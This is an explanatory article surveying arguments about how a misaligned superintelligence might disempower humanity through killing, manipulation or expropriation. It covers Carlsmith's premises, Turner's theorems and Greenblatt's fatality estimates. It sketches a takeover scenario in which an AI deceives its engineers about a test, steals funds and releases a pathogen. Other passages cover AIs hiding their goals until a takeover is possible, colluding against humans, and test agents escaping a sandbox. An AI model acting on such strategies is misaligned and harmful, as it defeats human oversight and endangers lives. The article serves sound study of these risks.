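# How a misaligned superintelligence might disempower humanity: the arguments about killing, manipulation and expropriation

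## The claim and the three routes to losing power

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems with goals their developers did not intend gain effectively all power, against human wishes. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world, and in 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that people should expect intelligent machines to take control at some stage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its modern form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Experts remain divided. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on modern AI, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take the threat seriously, while Yann LeCun has called it "preposterously ridiculous".

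The strongest common form of the claim is that a misaligned superintelligence will destroy humanity. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, calls this the conventional wisdom and then disputes it. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, defends a related claim in four steps. First, it is practically possible to build, by 2100, AI capable of disempowering humanity. Second, if people can build it, somebody will, because of competition and failures to coordinate. Third, giving such AI the goals its designers intend looks like a hard technical problem, so some of it may well end up with other goals. Fourth, such an AI would try to disempower humanity, because doing so would help with a large range of those other goals. Dung concludes that an AI that can disempower humanity and tries to do so will succeed.

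People make much the same argument in conversation. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Twelve speakers gave versions of the argument that misaligned superintelligence leads to self-preservation and resource gathering, and then to extinction or catastrophic harm. Four gave a shorter argument that a far more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent beings, who then cannot control it.

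The conventional wisdom is that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy humanity. Dung argues that it would disempower humanity, and gives extinction only as an example of how that might happen. An argument for one outcome doesn't by itself establish the other, so the two need to be kept distinct.

### What the terms mean

Superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by comparison, would roughly match capable people. Groups count because many systems working together could do what no single one can. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to mean machines with Nobel-level ability across many fields. Some definitions set a lower bar. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders,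 Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against superintelligence, requires only that the AI outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended. It need not be hostile or wholly indifferent to people. Thompson uses the word more narrowly, for an AI that gives human welfare no weight. An AI that cares about people a little would be misaligned in the broader sense but not in Thompson's, and it might treat the survivors of a takeover quite differently from an AI that doesn't care about them.

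Takeover means that misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power against human wishes. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which its author describes as low-effort and speculative, gives an unusually exact definition that excludes three cases. The first is power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with humans, provided the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. The second is power held by AIs that some group of humans controls. The third is any outcome in which digital successors of humans, such as minds copied into computers, hold an appreciable share of the power.

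Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. Bales distinguishes three forms. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them act as they otherwise would not. In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build decent lives, for instance by finding food and shelter or forming friendships. In disenfranchisement, humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Much of the debate about takeover concerns disenfranchisement, which Bales points out would rule out a human dictatorship as well as a democracy.

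Extinction is the death of every human. It almost always brings disempowerment, because nobody is left to make decisions, but humanity could also be disempowered without anyone being killed. Suppose that fifty years after a takeover several billion people live in warm houses, eat food from automated farms and see a doctor when they are ill. They hold elections, but the winners control nothing. AI systems decide how much land people may use, where the electricity goes and whether the population grows or shrinks, and no court or army can force them to change these decisions.

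Governments tend to use the broader term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses it for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents this definition alongside the one in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, under which control is lost once people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A stray program that nobody can shut down might meet that second definition and still pose very little threat. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) acknowledges that even an irreversible loss of control over some systems would not necessarily be catastrophic.

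### Killing, manipulation and expropriation

Writers on AI takeover most often describe three ways people might lose power. The first is that an AI might kill them, for example by designing and releasing a lethal pathogen.

It might manipulate them, which means changing what they believe or do by deception, pressure or exploiting their weaknesses. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give the example of an AI that talks people out of unplugging it. (Persuasion is the wider term and includes honest argument.)

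A misaligned superintelligence might also expropriate humans, taking their property or income without their consent through force, fraud or control of the law. Thompson gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc at the market price or steal it, and stealing is cheaper if nobody can punish the theft.

Killing can be a means to power, if a takeover is more likely to succeed with fewer people alive to resist it. It can also be a by-product of using power. Redwood Research considers an AI that expands industry until the oceans boil, without seeking human deaths for their own sake, and Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking on the engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. Finally, killing can be an aim in itself, if training happens to leave an AI with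 preferences about what becomes of humans, though Redwood Research thinks this is unlikely.

Manipulation is usually a means to another end. An AI deceives its overseers because their trust is useful to it, and once it holds all power, it needs that trust much less. One exception is an AI that values human approval for its own sake and alters people's minds to get it.

Expropriation can be a means to a takeover or a result of one. Money, land and computers help with almost any project, so an AI system could gain power by stealing them early. After a takeover, AI systems may control everything of value and give the former owners an allowance or nothing.

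A single takeover could use all three. In one scenario, a company's most capable system is working towards a goal nobody meant to give it. It persuades the engineers who supervise it that an alarming test result came from a faulty test, so they leave it running. It then breaks into bank accounts and spends the money on computers in countries where the company has no reach. When governments start closing data centres, it releases a pathogen that leaves them without the staff to continue. With no opposition left, it takes the mines, farms and power stations that people own, and over the following decades the heat from its factories kills most of the survivors. The system starts with manipulation, expropriates property both to gain power and after gaining it, and kills people first as a weapon and later as a side effect.

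Most of these steps have substitutes. An AI that was good enough at persuasion might never need the pathogen, and one that was poor at it might reach the same position by stealing. Showing that no pathogen could kill everyone would therefore be strong evidence against extinction by disease but only weak evidence against takeover. The routes can also conflict. Killing people removes their labor and support, and Redwood Research allows that an AI might spare people to keep human allies during a transitional period. Similarly, Thompson argues that an AI whose income comes from what people produce has a reason to keep them producing.

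### Three questions that people often run together

*Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, separates the reasons to think AI might seek power, the reasons to think it might obtain power, and the question of whether catastrophe would follow. People can easily settle one of these issues and assume they have settled all three.

Here, a system "wants" something if it selects actions because they promote that goal. Rendall and colleagues stress that this does not require consciousness. The usual reason for expecting such a system to seek power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

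Whether an AI could take over is a question of capability. The Cold Takes blog essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* isolates that question with a thought experiment in which highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as the Earth's population and growing fast in number, try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. If that would be alarming, a similar number of AIs without bodies should be too. The comparison helps answer the objection that software cannot hurt anyone, but it assumes that the AIs are working together and trying to bring down civilisation.

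Bales thinks writers have neglected the question of what would happen to people, and he finds a gap in the usual reasoning about it. If AI systems gain power, people must lose it only if the power in question is power *over* them. Power *to* do things can grow for everyone at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients. The arguments that AI would seek power concern power *to*, so a further argument is needed to show that humans would end up with less.

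Bales looks for that further argument and finds several candidates, each of which holds only under certain conditions. An AI might rule people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. But a weak AI could not do this, and a very strong one might have no use for human workers and face no threat from them. The motive is clearest for an AI of intermediate strength, and Bales leaves open whether AI will ever pass through that stage. A very strong AI might still ruin people's lives by rebuilding the world around them. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is still speculative.

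The answers also affect one another. An AI that doubts it would win a fight has a reason to trade, even if it would prefer to rule. How bad the outcome would be is a separate question. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) treats the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He grants that someone who thinks highly of the future the AIs would create could disagree.

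### When people use AI to seize power

A government, a company or a small group could use obedient AI to seize power over everyone else. This differs from an AI takeover because the AI does what its controllers ask, and a very small number of humans still make the decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate challenge. Rendall and colleagues make the same distinction in international politics: a state with superintelligence might come to stand above all other states, but an AI that escapes control might take that position itself.

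In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma in which misaligned AGI may disempower humanity, while aligned AGI gives enormous power to people who probably cannot be trusted with it. Protecting against one of these dangers can worsen the other.

Some cases fall between a takeover by an AI and a takeover by a person using one. Rendall and colleagues cite the suggestion that an AI could send copies of its own code to foreign governments with a promise of world domination. A ruler who accepted would believe that he was using the AI. Whether the ruler or the AI had taken over would depend on which could overrule the other at the end. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how human influence could also dwindle without any person or AI seizing power, as AI replaces people in work, culture and government.

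### AI in December 2026 and the kinds of evidence

As of December 2026, no AI system is superintelligent, meaning better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues, writing in the autumn, still called superintelligence "only a theoretical possibility". But existing AI is very capable and already helps to build its successors. In January, Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products, including its own AI, and that Amodei expected his country of geniuses within a year or two. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment found a way onto the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI realised this only afterwards.

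All the evidence about what a superintelligence would do is therefore indirect. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed that evidence in 2023. According to Rendall and colleagues, she found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

Philosophical argument can show what follows from a set of assumptions and expose a step that does not follow, as Bales does with the two senses of power, but it can't establish that future systems will have the goals assumed. Economic models have the same limit, but building one requires stating the conditions under which a stronger party would rob a weaker one or trade with it. Feasibility studies examine whether biology, physics and engineering would allow a given act, such as killing every person on Earth. They can rule out a method, but only one the researchers have considered.

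Historical cases show what has happened when one group of people held a great advantage over another. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collects past events that might serve as a starting point for forecasts, but acknowledges that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. Writing out a scenario tests whether each step of a takeover story follows from the last, but detail alone does not make the story likely.

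Experiments can establish cause and effect, but only for present-day people and systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Observing AI in ordinary use is more realistic but less controlled. In one clinical study described in the same report, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI support. The doctors had come to depend on AI, but no AI had sought that dependence. Surveys record what experts believe, and they carry more weight when the experts have evidence to draw on. Experts have had little evidence about loss of control, and the interim report of 2024 warned that their opinion can offer guidance there but "cannot replace research".

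## The argument from misaligned goals to an AI takeover

The usual argument for expecting an AI takeover, including Dung's version, starts from a superintelligence with goals its makers didn't intend. More power would help it achieve those goals. People would stand in its way, because they could switch it off and because they own most of the resources it could use. It would be capable enough to beat them.

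In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith compares a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup, whereas the AI would work against anyone trying to contain it, perhaps with more skill than they had.

### How an AI could end up with the wrong goals

Developers train a modern AI by rewarding behaviour that scores well on some measure, rather than by writing out its goals. The measure can differ from what they want. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes a system that was rewarded when few tomatoes were visibly dry. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them.

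Even a well-chosen reward can produce the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. One agent was trained to open chests with keys, but it also learned to pursue the keys for their own sake. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about a superintelligence from systems this simple. He considers an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that a system that has learned from text on nearly every subject is much less likely to misread an instruction so crudely.

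Thorstad accepts that future AI will probably be misaligned to some degree. But an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without threatening anyone. To seek a takeover, an AI would have to care very little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it was willing to disempower people for it.

The conversation with GPT-4o is good evidence that AI will not take words too literally, but much weaker evidence about its motives, since a system can know what people consider right without caring about it. Thorstad acknowledges that a system trying to disempower people would be unlikely to announce its plans. Researchers have since found some signs of unwanted goals by testing how current models behave, which is more informative than asking them.

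Bales lists several other ways the first step could fail. Developers might control an AI's goals imperfectly but still well enough to give it a minimal respect for people. Training might leave it with firm rules against harming people, whatever its other goals. Or companies might decline to release systems that lacked this minimal respect. He doesn't try to settle how likely any of these is.

### Why most goals would give an AI a reason to seek power

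Suppose one AI has the goal of proving theorems, another of mapping the seabed and a third of making a particular football club win every match. Despite their different goals, all three would do better with more money and computers, and none could pursue its goal after being switched off. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with different goals would have reason to seek the same means. Stephen Omohundro described it in 2008 and Bostrom developed it in 2012. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives Bostrom's list of these shared means: staying in existence, protecting their current goals from change, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. Later writers added keeping options open.

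How much power an AI would want depends on its goal. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung contrast closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, with open-ended ones, such as maximising pleasure, which have no limit in time or space. An AI with a closed-ended goal would soon have all the power it could use, while one with an open-ended goal could nearly always use more. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think developers have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals.

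Thorstad's main objection is that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it no matter what else it must give up. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The argument for takeover has to show that an AI would seek so much power that its success would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that it would seek some power isn't enough, since most people seek some money and influence. Thorstad finds that leading statements of instrumental convergence often establish only that power would be useful to an AI.

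He adds that most people find ruling the world unappealing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Neither side offers data, and people may be a poor guide to how AI would behave.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin makes a related objection, that extreme power is not generally more useful than a moderate amount. Seeking extreme power has drawbacks, and an AI might find more direct ways to reach its goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for an AI far superior to its opponents. The AI could also seek power while pursuing its goal more directly, just as people look after their health in other ways even if drinking water is the most important thing they do to stay alive.

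Other critics doubt that an AI would pursue any single goal consistently. They think it might instead have competing habits that each apply in certain situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that training keeps habits that work, and that gathering power often works. They also expect any generally intelligent AI to be able to plan and so to recognize that power is useful. Still, they claim only that the argument is credible, and they think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

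### An attempt at a mathematical proof

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved several theorems about power-seeking. In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and chooses the route with the highest total reward. Its power in a state is roughly the total reward it can collect from there, averaged over the different ways rewards might be assigned to the states.

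A simplified case shows how the theorems work. A very patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three places, any of which it can reach and stay in forever. Each of the four possible endings has a different reward. Shutting down has the highest reward in only six of the 24 ways to distribute the rewards. The agent therefore does better by staying on under three quarters of the possible goals, although none of them includes a wish to survive. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer.

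Thorstad replies with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. Developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland had ten places and the room still had three, Dreamland would contain the best ending in 10 out of every 13 cases, so by Turner's method most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If they would, developers have an easy solution. But a sophisticated agent might see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.

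Thorstad also objects that training doesn't produce random goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, for example, and having other bad options, such as blackmail or murder, does not make him likely to choose one. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow similarly concludes that random desires would make some choices more likely but would not guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* tries to derive the incentive to seek power without assuming random goals, but concedes that an incentive of unknown strength is not enough for a prediction.

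These objections show that the theorems don't prove an AI would take over. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that an agent avoiding shutdown would go on to gather resources at others' expense. But the objections don't apply to the simpler point that an AI with an open-ended goal and little concern for people would have a reason to take power if it could. Whether anyone will build such an AI depends on how training shapes its goals, which the theorems don't cover.

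### Decisive strategic advantage

An AI that expected to lose a fight with humanity would have a good reason to behave well. Many versions of the argument therefore involve a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in capability large enough to overpower all opposition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how one might arise. Once AI does most AI research, whoever has the best AI also makes the fastest progress, so the gap keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to develop defences against nuclear missiles, cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, and automated factories that mass-produce drones. Eventually it can disarm everyone else with little loss to itself.

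One project's head start over another might matter very little or might be decisive, depending on how fast AI progresses. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If AI doubles in capability every year, the leader's systems are about 19% more capable, but if it doubles every month, they are eight times as capable. Capability doesn't really come in units like this, but the principle holds.

Amadori and colleagues describe a contest between countries or companies, but a misaligned AI could inherit the winner's position, as Rendall and colleagues warn might happen if a superintelligence escaped control. But they also report that the political scientist James Fearon argues states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and that others think espionage would soon wipe out any lead. Espionage would do less to protect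 humanity from the AI itself, because a stolen copy of a misaligned AI would also be misaligned.

According to Bales, an AI this strong would probably already dominate people in one sense, because it could control them at any time, even if it never did. He also notes that AI systems could set up institutions that limited their own power over humans.

### The chess argument

AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, argues that people might have good reason to expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity without being able to say how. It compares this to playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. An ordinary player can easily predict that Carlsen will win, but not which moves he will use, since anyone who could reliably predict those would be as good as he is.

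According to AISafety.info, the argument works only if there are very many possible strategies, so that a better player can find surprisingly good ones. Chess and Go meet this condition, but noughts and crosses does not, since a careful child can draw against any opponent. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses Go to show how quickly AI can overtake people. It reports that the program AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about Go to being better than any human.

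The real world certainly has enough possible strategies. But it differs from chess in several other ways.

A superintelligence might not be able to overpower humanity if it started with far fewer resources. Even Magnus Carlsen would lose a chess game to a competent amateur with a full set of pieces if he had only a king and a few pawns. Humanity begins with the armies, power stations and factories, and Carlsmith notes that the world's infrastructure suits human use. An AI would first have to acquire resources, perhaps by hacking, earning money or persuading people to help. This becomes easier as people automate more of the economy and put AI in charge of it.

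Real-world plans also take longer to carry out than chess moves. Carlsmith points out that some research needs laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and that a chip factory costs billions of dollars. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who make the same point about procurement and production. An AI might design a better chip in an afternoon and then wait years for someone to build the factory. Greater intelligence could let it run fewer experiments, but some would still take time.

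An AI planning a takeover might also lack information, unlike a chess player, who can see the whole board. It might not know which computers its overseers were secretly monitoring or how a particular general would react to a threat. It could learn some of this by spying. But it couldn't practise the whole attempt the way AlphaGo Zero practised Go, by playing against itself under fixed rules, because nobody has a complete set of rules for how governments behave in a crisis.

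Even a very capable AI could fail to take over through bad luck. Skill tends to outweigh luck over many attempts, but the AI might get only one, because failure would alert everyone. A plan that needed ten steps to succeed, each with an independent 90% chance, would work only about 35% of the time. An AI could improve its odds by preparing alternatives and by waiting. Carlsmith thinks a misaligned system might behave well long after its release, until an attempt was worth the risk.

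The chess argument is therefore a good reply to people who think a takeover is impossible because nobody can describe the winning plan, but it doesn't show that a winning plan exists. It is most convincing for something like hacking, where an AI can practise easily and find out at once whether an attack worked, and less convincing where success depends on slow physical work or on events that happen only once.

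AISafety.info also compares people with chimpanzees, who are physically stronger than humans but would lose a war against them. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. Chimpanzees also did nothing to shape human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI they build.

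### Would rival AIs keep one another in check?

The world will probably contain many advanced AI systems, made by different companies and pursuing different goals. If one of them tried to seize power, the others would have reason to stop it. People could also use AI systems they trust to monitor the others. On this view, no single system would get far enough ahead to take over.

Carlsmith answers that the AIs might work together. Copies of one system might share information and coordinate much better than human groups do, so a million copies could behave more like a single opponent. He thinks even systems with quite different goals could cooperate against humans. Trustworthy AI might also be at a disadvantage. If making a system safe costs money or makes it less capable, cautious developers will have weaker systems than reckless developers.

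Bales treats cooperation between AIs as an open question. The answer depends partly on whether AIs can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, whether humans have anything to offer as allies, and whether AIs have better ways of making agreements with each other than with humans. For example, an AI that could inspect another's code might trust that AI more than it could trust a government.

Rivalry between AIs wouldn't be enough to protect people. Two empires fighting over a colony may keep each other from winning for decades, but the people who live there still don't govern it. People would be safer if some of the strongest AIs cared about them or needed their help.

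### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimated a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Carlsmith described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

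| Premise | Original estimate, April 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
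| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

Multiplying the original estimates gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith calls the number highly unstable. When he tried lower and higher values for each premise, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In late 2025 he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits.

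The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that dangerous AI would be possible, profitable and hard to align, but they were much less worried about what would happen next. Carlsmith also expects people to respond to early failures by recalling products, passing laws and making international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. The superforecasters seem far more confident than he is that such responses would be enough. They also doubted that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, though Carlsmith regards that as largely an ethical question.

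Multiplying so many probabilities can give too low an answer. Forecasters may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, or may not fully assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones. Six premises at 80% each give only 26%. The superforecasters' figures multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the argument as a whole. Carlsmith checked his result using a version with only three premises and again got about 5%, although he admits he was used to thinking in terms of six. He also notes that an AI catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false.

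Events since 2021 have mostly strengthened the first two premises. AI agents now do much of the programming at leading AI companies, and Amadori and colleagues found a marked increase in the number of companies explicitly trying to build superintelligence. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other estimates roughly doubles his overall probability, to 9.9%.

The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Language models understand instructions far better than the systems in the tomato and key examples, but they sometimes show unwanted goals too. AI has caused nothing close to the $1 trillion of damage in the fourth premise, but the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face showed that it can cause unintended harm before its developers notice. No event has yet tested whether such failures could grow until they disempowered humanity.

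### Is disaster the default?

MIRI believes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It argues that AI won't stop at the human level, partly because transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire and developers can add computing power far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain. It expects a superintelligence to pursue goals and expects those goals to be wrong. MIRI thinks governments could still prevent the catastrophe if they respond aggressively enough.

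MIRI's claim is stronger than Carlsmith's. He gave only a 40% chance that building safe AI would be much harder than building dangerous AI that people would still want to use, and MIRI's conclusion makes sense only if that figure is much higher. MIRI also predicts that everyone will die, which requires a further argument about what an AI would do with people after taking over.

Carlsmith nevertheless shares much of MIRI's alarm. He wrote in 2025 that no one had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, including Anthropic, which he was about to join. The best plan he knew of was to get lucky, or to have less capable AI solve the problem in time. Bales is more optimistic. He guesses that AI won't have an insatiable desire for power, partly because he expects people to act to reduce the risk. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking fail, though this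 doesn't show that such power-seeking won't happen. Amadori and colleagues describe another group of experts who expect AI to replace people in much of their work without giving anyone overwhelming military power or causing human extinction.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether people will be able to learn from their mistakes. Engineers usually make a technology safe by finding out why it failed and trying again. If AI improves over many years, weaker systems will probably misbehave in ways that people can survive and correct. But if it goes from manageable to overwhelming within a few months, or if misaligned systems hide their goals until they can take over, people might not get another chance after the first serious failure.

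## Arguments over whether an AI in control would kill people

A misaligned AI that had taken over, or was close to doing so, might kill everyone, kill some people or leave almost everyone alive. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world. They disagree more about whether humanity would go extinct as a result.

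Both sides mostly accept that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have such a reason and how strong the reason would need to be. They usually assume that the AI would be physically able to kill everyone.

In notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance that everyone dies, and that on average about half of all people die. His broad definition of death includes changing someone without their informed consent so much that they become a very different person, and copying their mind into a computer if they would object on reflection. He counts humanity as extinct if the takeover leaves no humans within 300 years.

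### Killing as a by-product, a means or an aim

Greenblatt thinks an AI's industrial expansion would by default kill everyone as a by-product. The AI could overheat the planet, and it could take apart living things, and eventually the Earth itself, for energy and materials.

Greenblatt expects an AI to kill more people to win or keep power if it is relatively weak, because it would be less sure of winning otherwise. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely that at least one would benefit from something like a pandemic.

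Greenblatt nevertheless gives some weight to the fact that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Critics reply that the leaders of a coup want a population to rule, while an AI might have no use for one. He answers that mass killing can also provoke a stronger response, so an AI that could gain power gradually might do better to avoid it.

An AI that wanted to harm people as an end in itself might, for example, rewire everyone's brain to approve of it. Greenblatt would count this as killing them. He considers such goals unlikely because he thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably choose something less specific than the condition of the people alive at the time.

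### What it would cost to spare humanity

An AI could keep people alive by building shelters and moving everyone into them before it ruined the environment. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

Greenblatt compares that delay with everything the AI could ever reach, including other galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies move permanently out of reach while the AI waits, but this happens over billions of years. If they all moved out of reach at a steady rate over ten billion years, the AI would lose one ten-billionth of the total by waiting a year and less than a hundred-billionth by waiting a month. Greenblatt himself estimates that sparing people would probably use well under a billionth of the total. Leaving the Earth intact would use more than sheltering people, though probably still less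 than a billionth, and keeping people only as digital copies might use about a trillionth.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that a low price is no protection by itself. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and could leave a gap so that light still reaches the Earth. The Earth has a radius of about 6,400 km and is about 150 million km from the Sun, so the gap would let through this fraction of the Sun's light:

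6,400² ÷ (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 0.00000000045

The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will.

Greenblatt could accept all of this. He argues that sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources that even a very weak motive would be enough. Yudkowsky also grants that Arnault could spend the $77 if he wanted to. The small amount of resources needed therefore matters only if the AI cares about people at least slightly or has something to gain from sparing them.

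### How a weak motive could fail

Greenblatt gives several reasons, including impatience, why an AI with a weak motive to spare people might let them die anyway. An AI that cared mostly about the near future might regard a month's delay as a serious loss, far more than one part in a million. But such an AI would have less reason to attempt a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

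Competition between AIs is another reason they might not spare people. Suppose two rivals have equally large industries, each doubling every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its industry ends up half the size of the other's. The delay makes almost no difference to what the two AIs have together in the long run, but it could make the one that paused lose a war with its rival. If they trusted each other, they could avoid this by agreeing to both pause.

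An AI that cared very slightly about keeping people alive might still never get around to it. People and organisations often neglect things they care about very slightly, even when doing them would take little effort. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might handle such small priorities better, but he isn't sure.

Another objection, from a reader of the notes, is that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, which is an enormous amount to give up for something the AI barely values. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Greenblatt replied that he means a motive strong enough for the AI to give up a billionth of its resources. He thinks this is a fairly natural way to care about others, since most people wouldn't kill an alien species to gain one more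 galaxy. His estimate therefore requires the AI to have more than a faint preference for people being alive.

### Greenblatt's estimate step by step

Greenblatt first considers industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to spare people, and a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough. The chance of a sufficient motive is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly 70%.

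He then cuts the chance of failure from 20% to 15%, because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares much more than slightly, which would usually overcome the problems above. This gives a survival chance of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which makes survival a little more likely. He ends up with about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. On average it kills about 30% of people: 15 percentage points from extinction, about 7 from other cases in which a large fraction die, and about 7 from cases in which fewer do.

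He gives an 8% chance that an active wish to harm people leads to many deaths, including a 4% chance that it leads to extinction. Assuming that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction, he guesses that the AI's efforts to win or keep power kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

If the three causes are independent, the chance that none of them leads to extinction is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.78. The chance of extinction is then 22%, though Greenblatt puts it at about 25%. He estimates that around 35% of people die in the other 75% of cases. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51, or about half.

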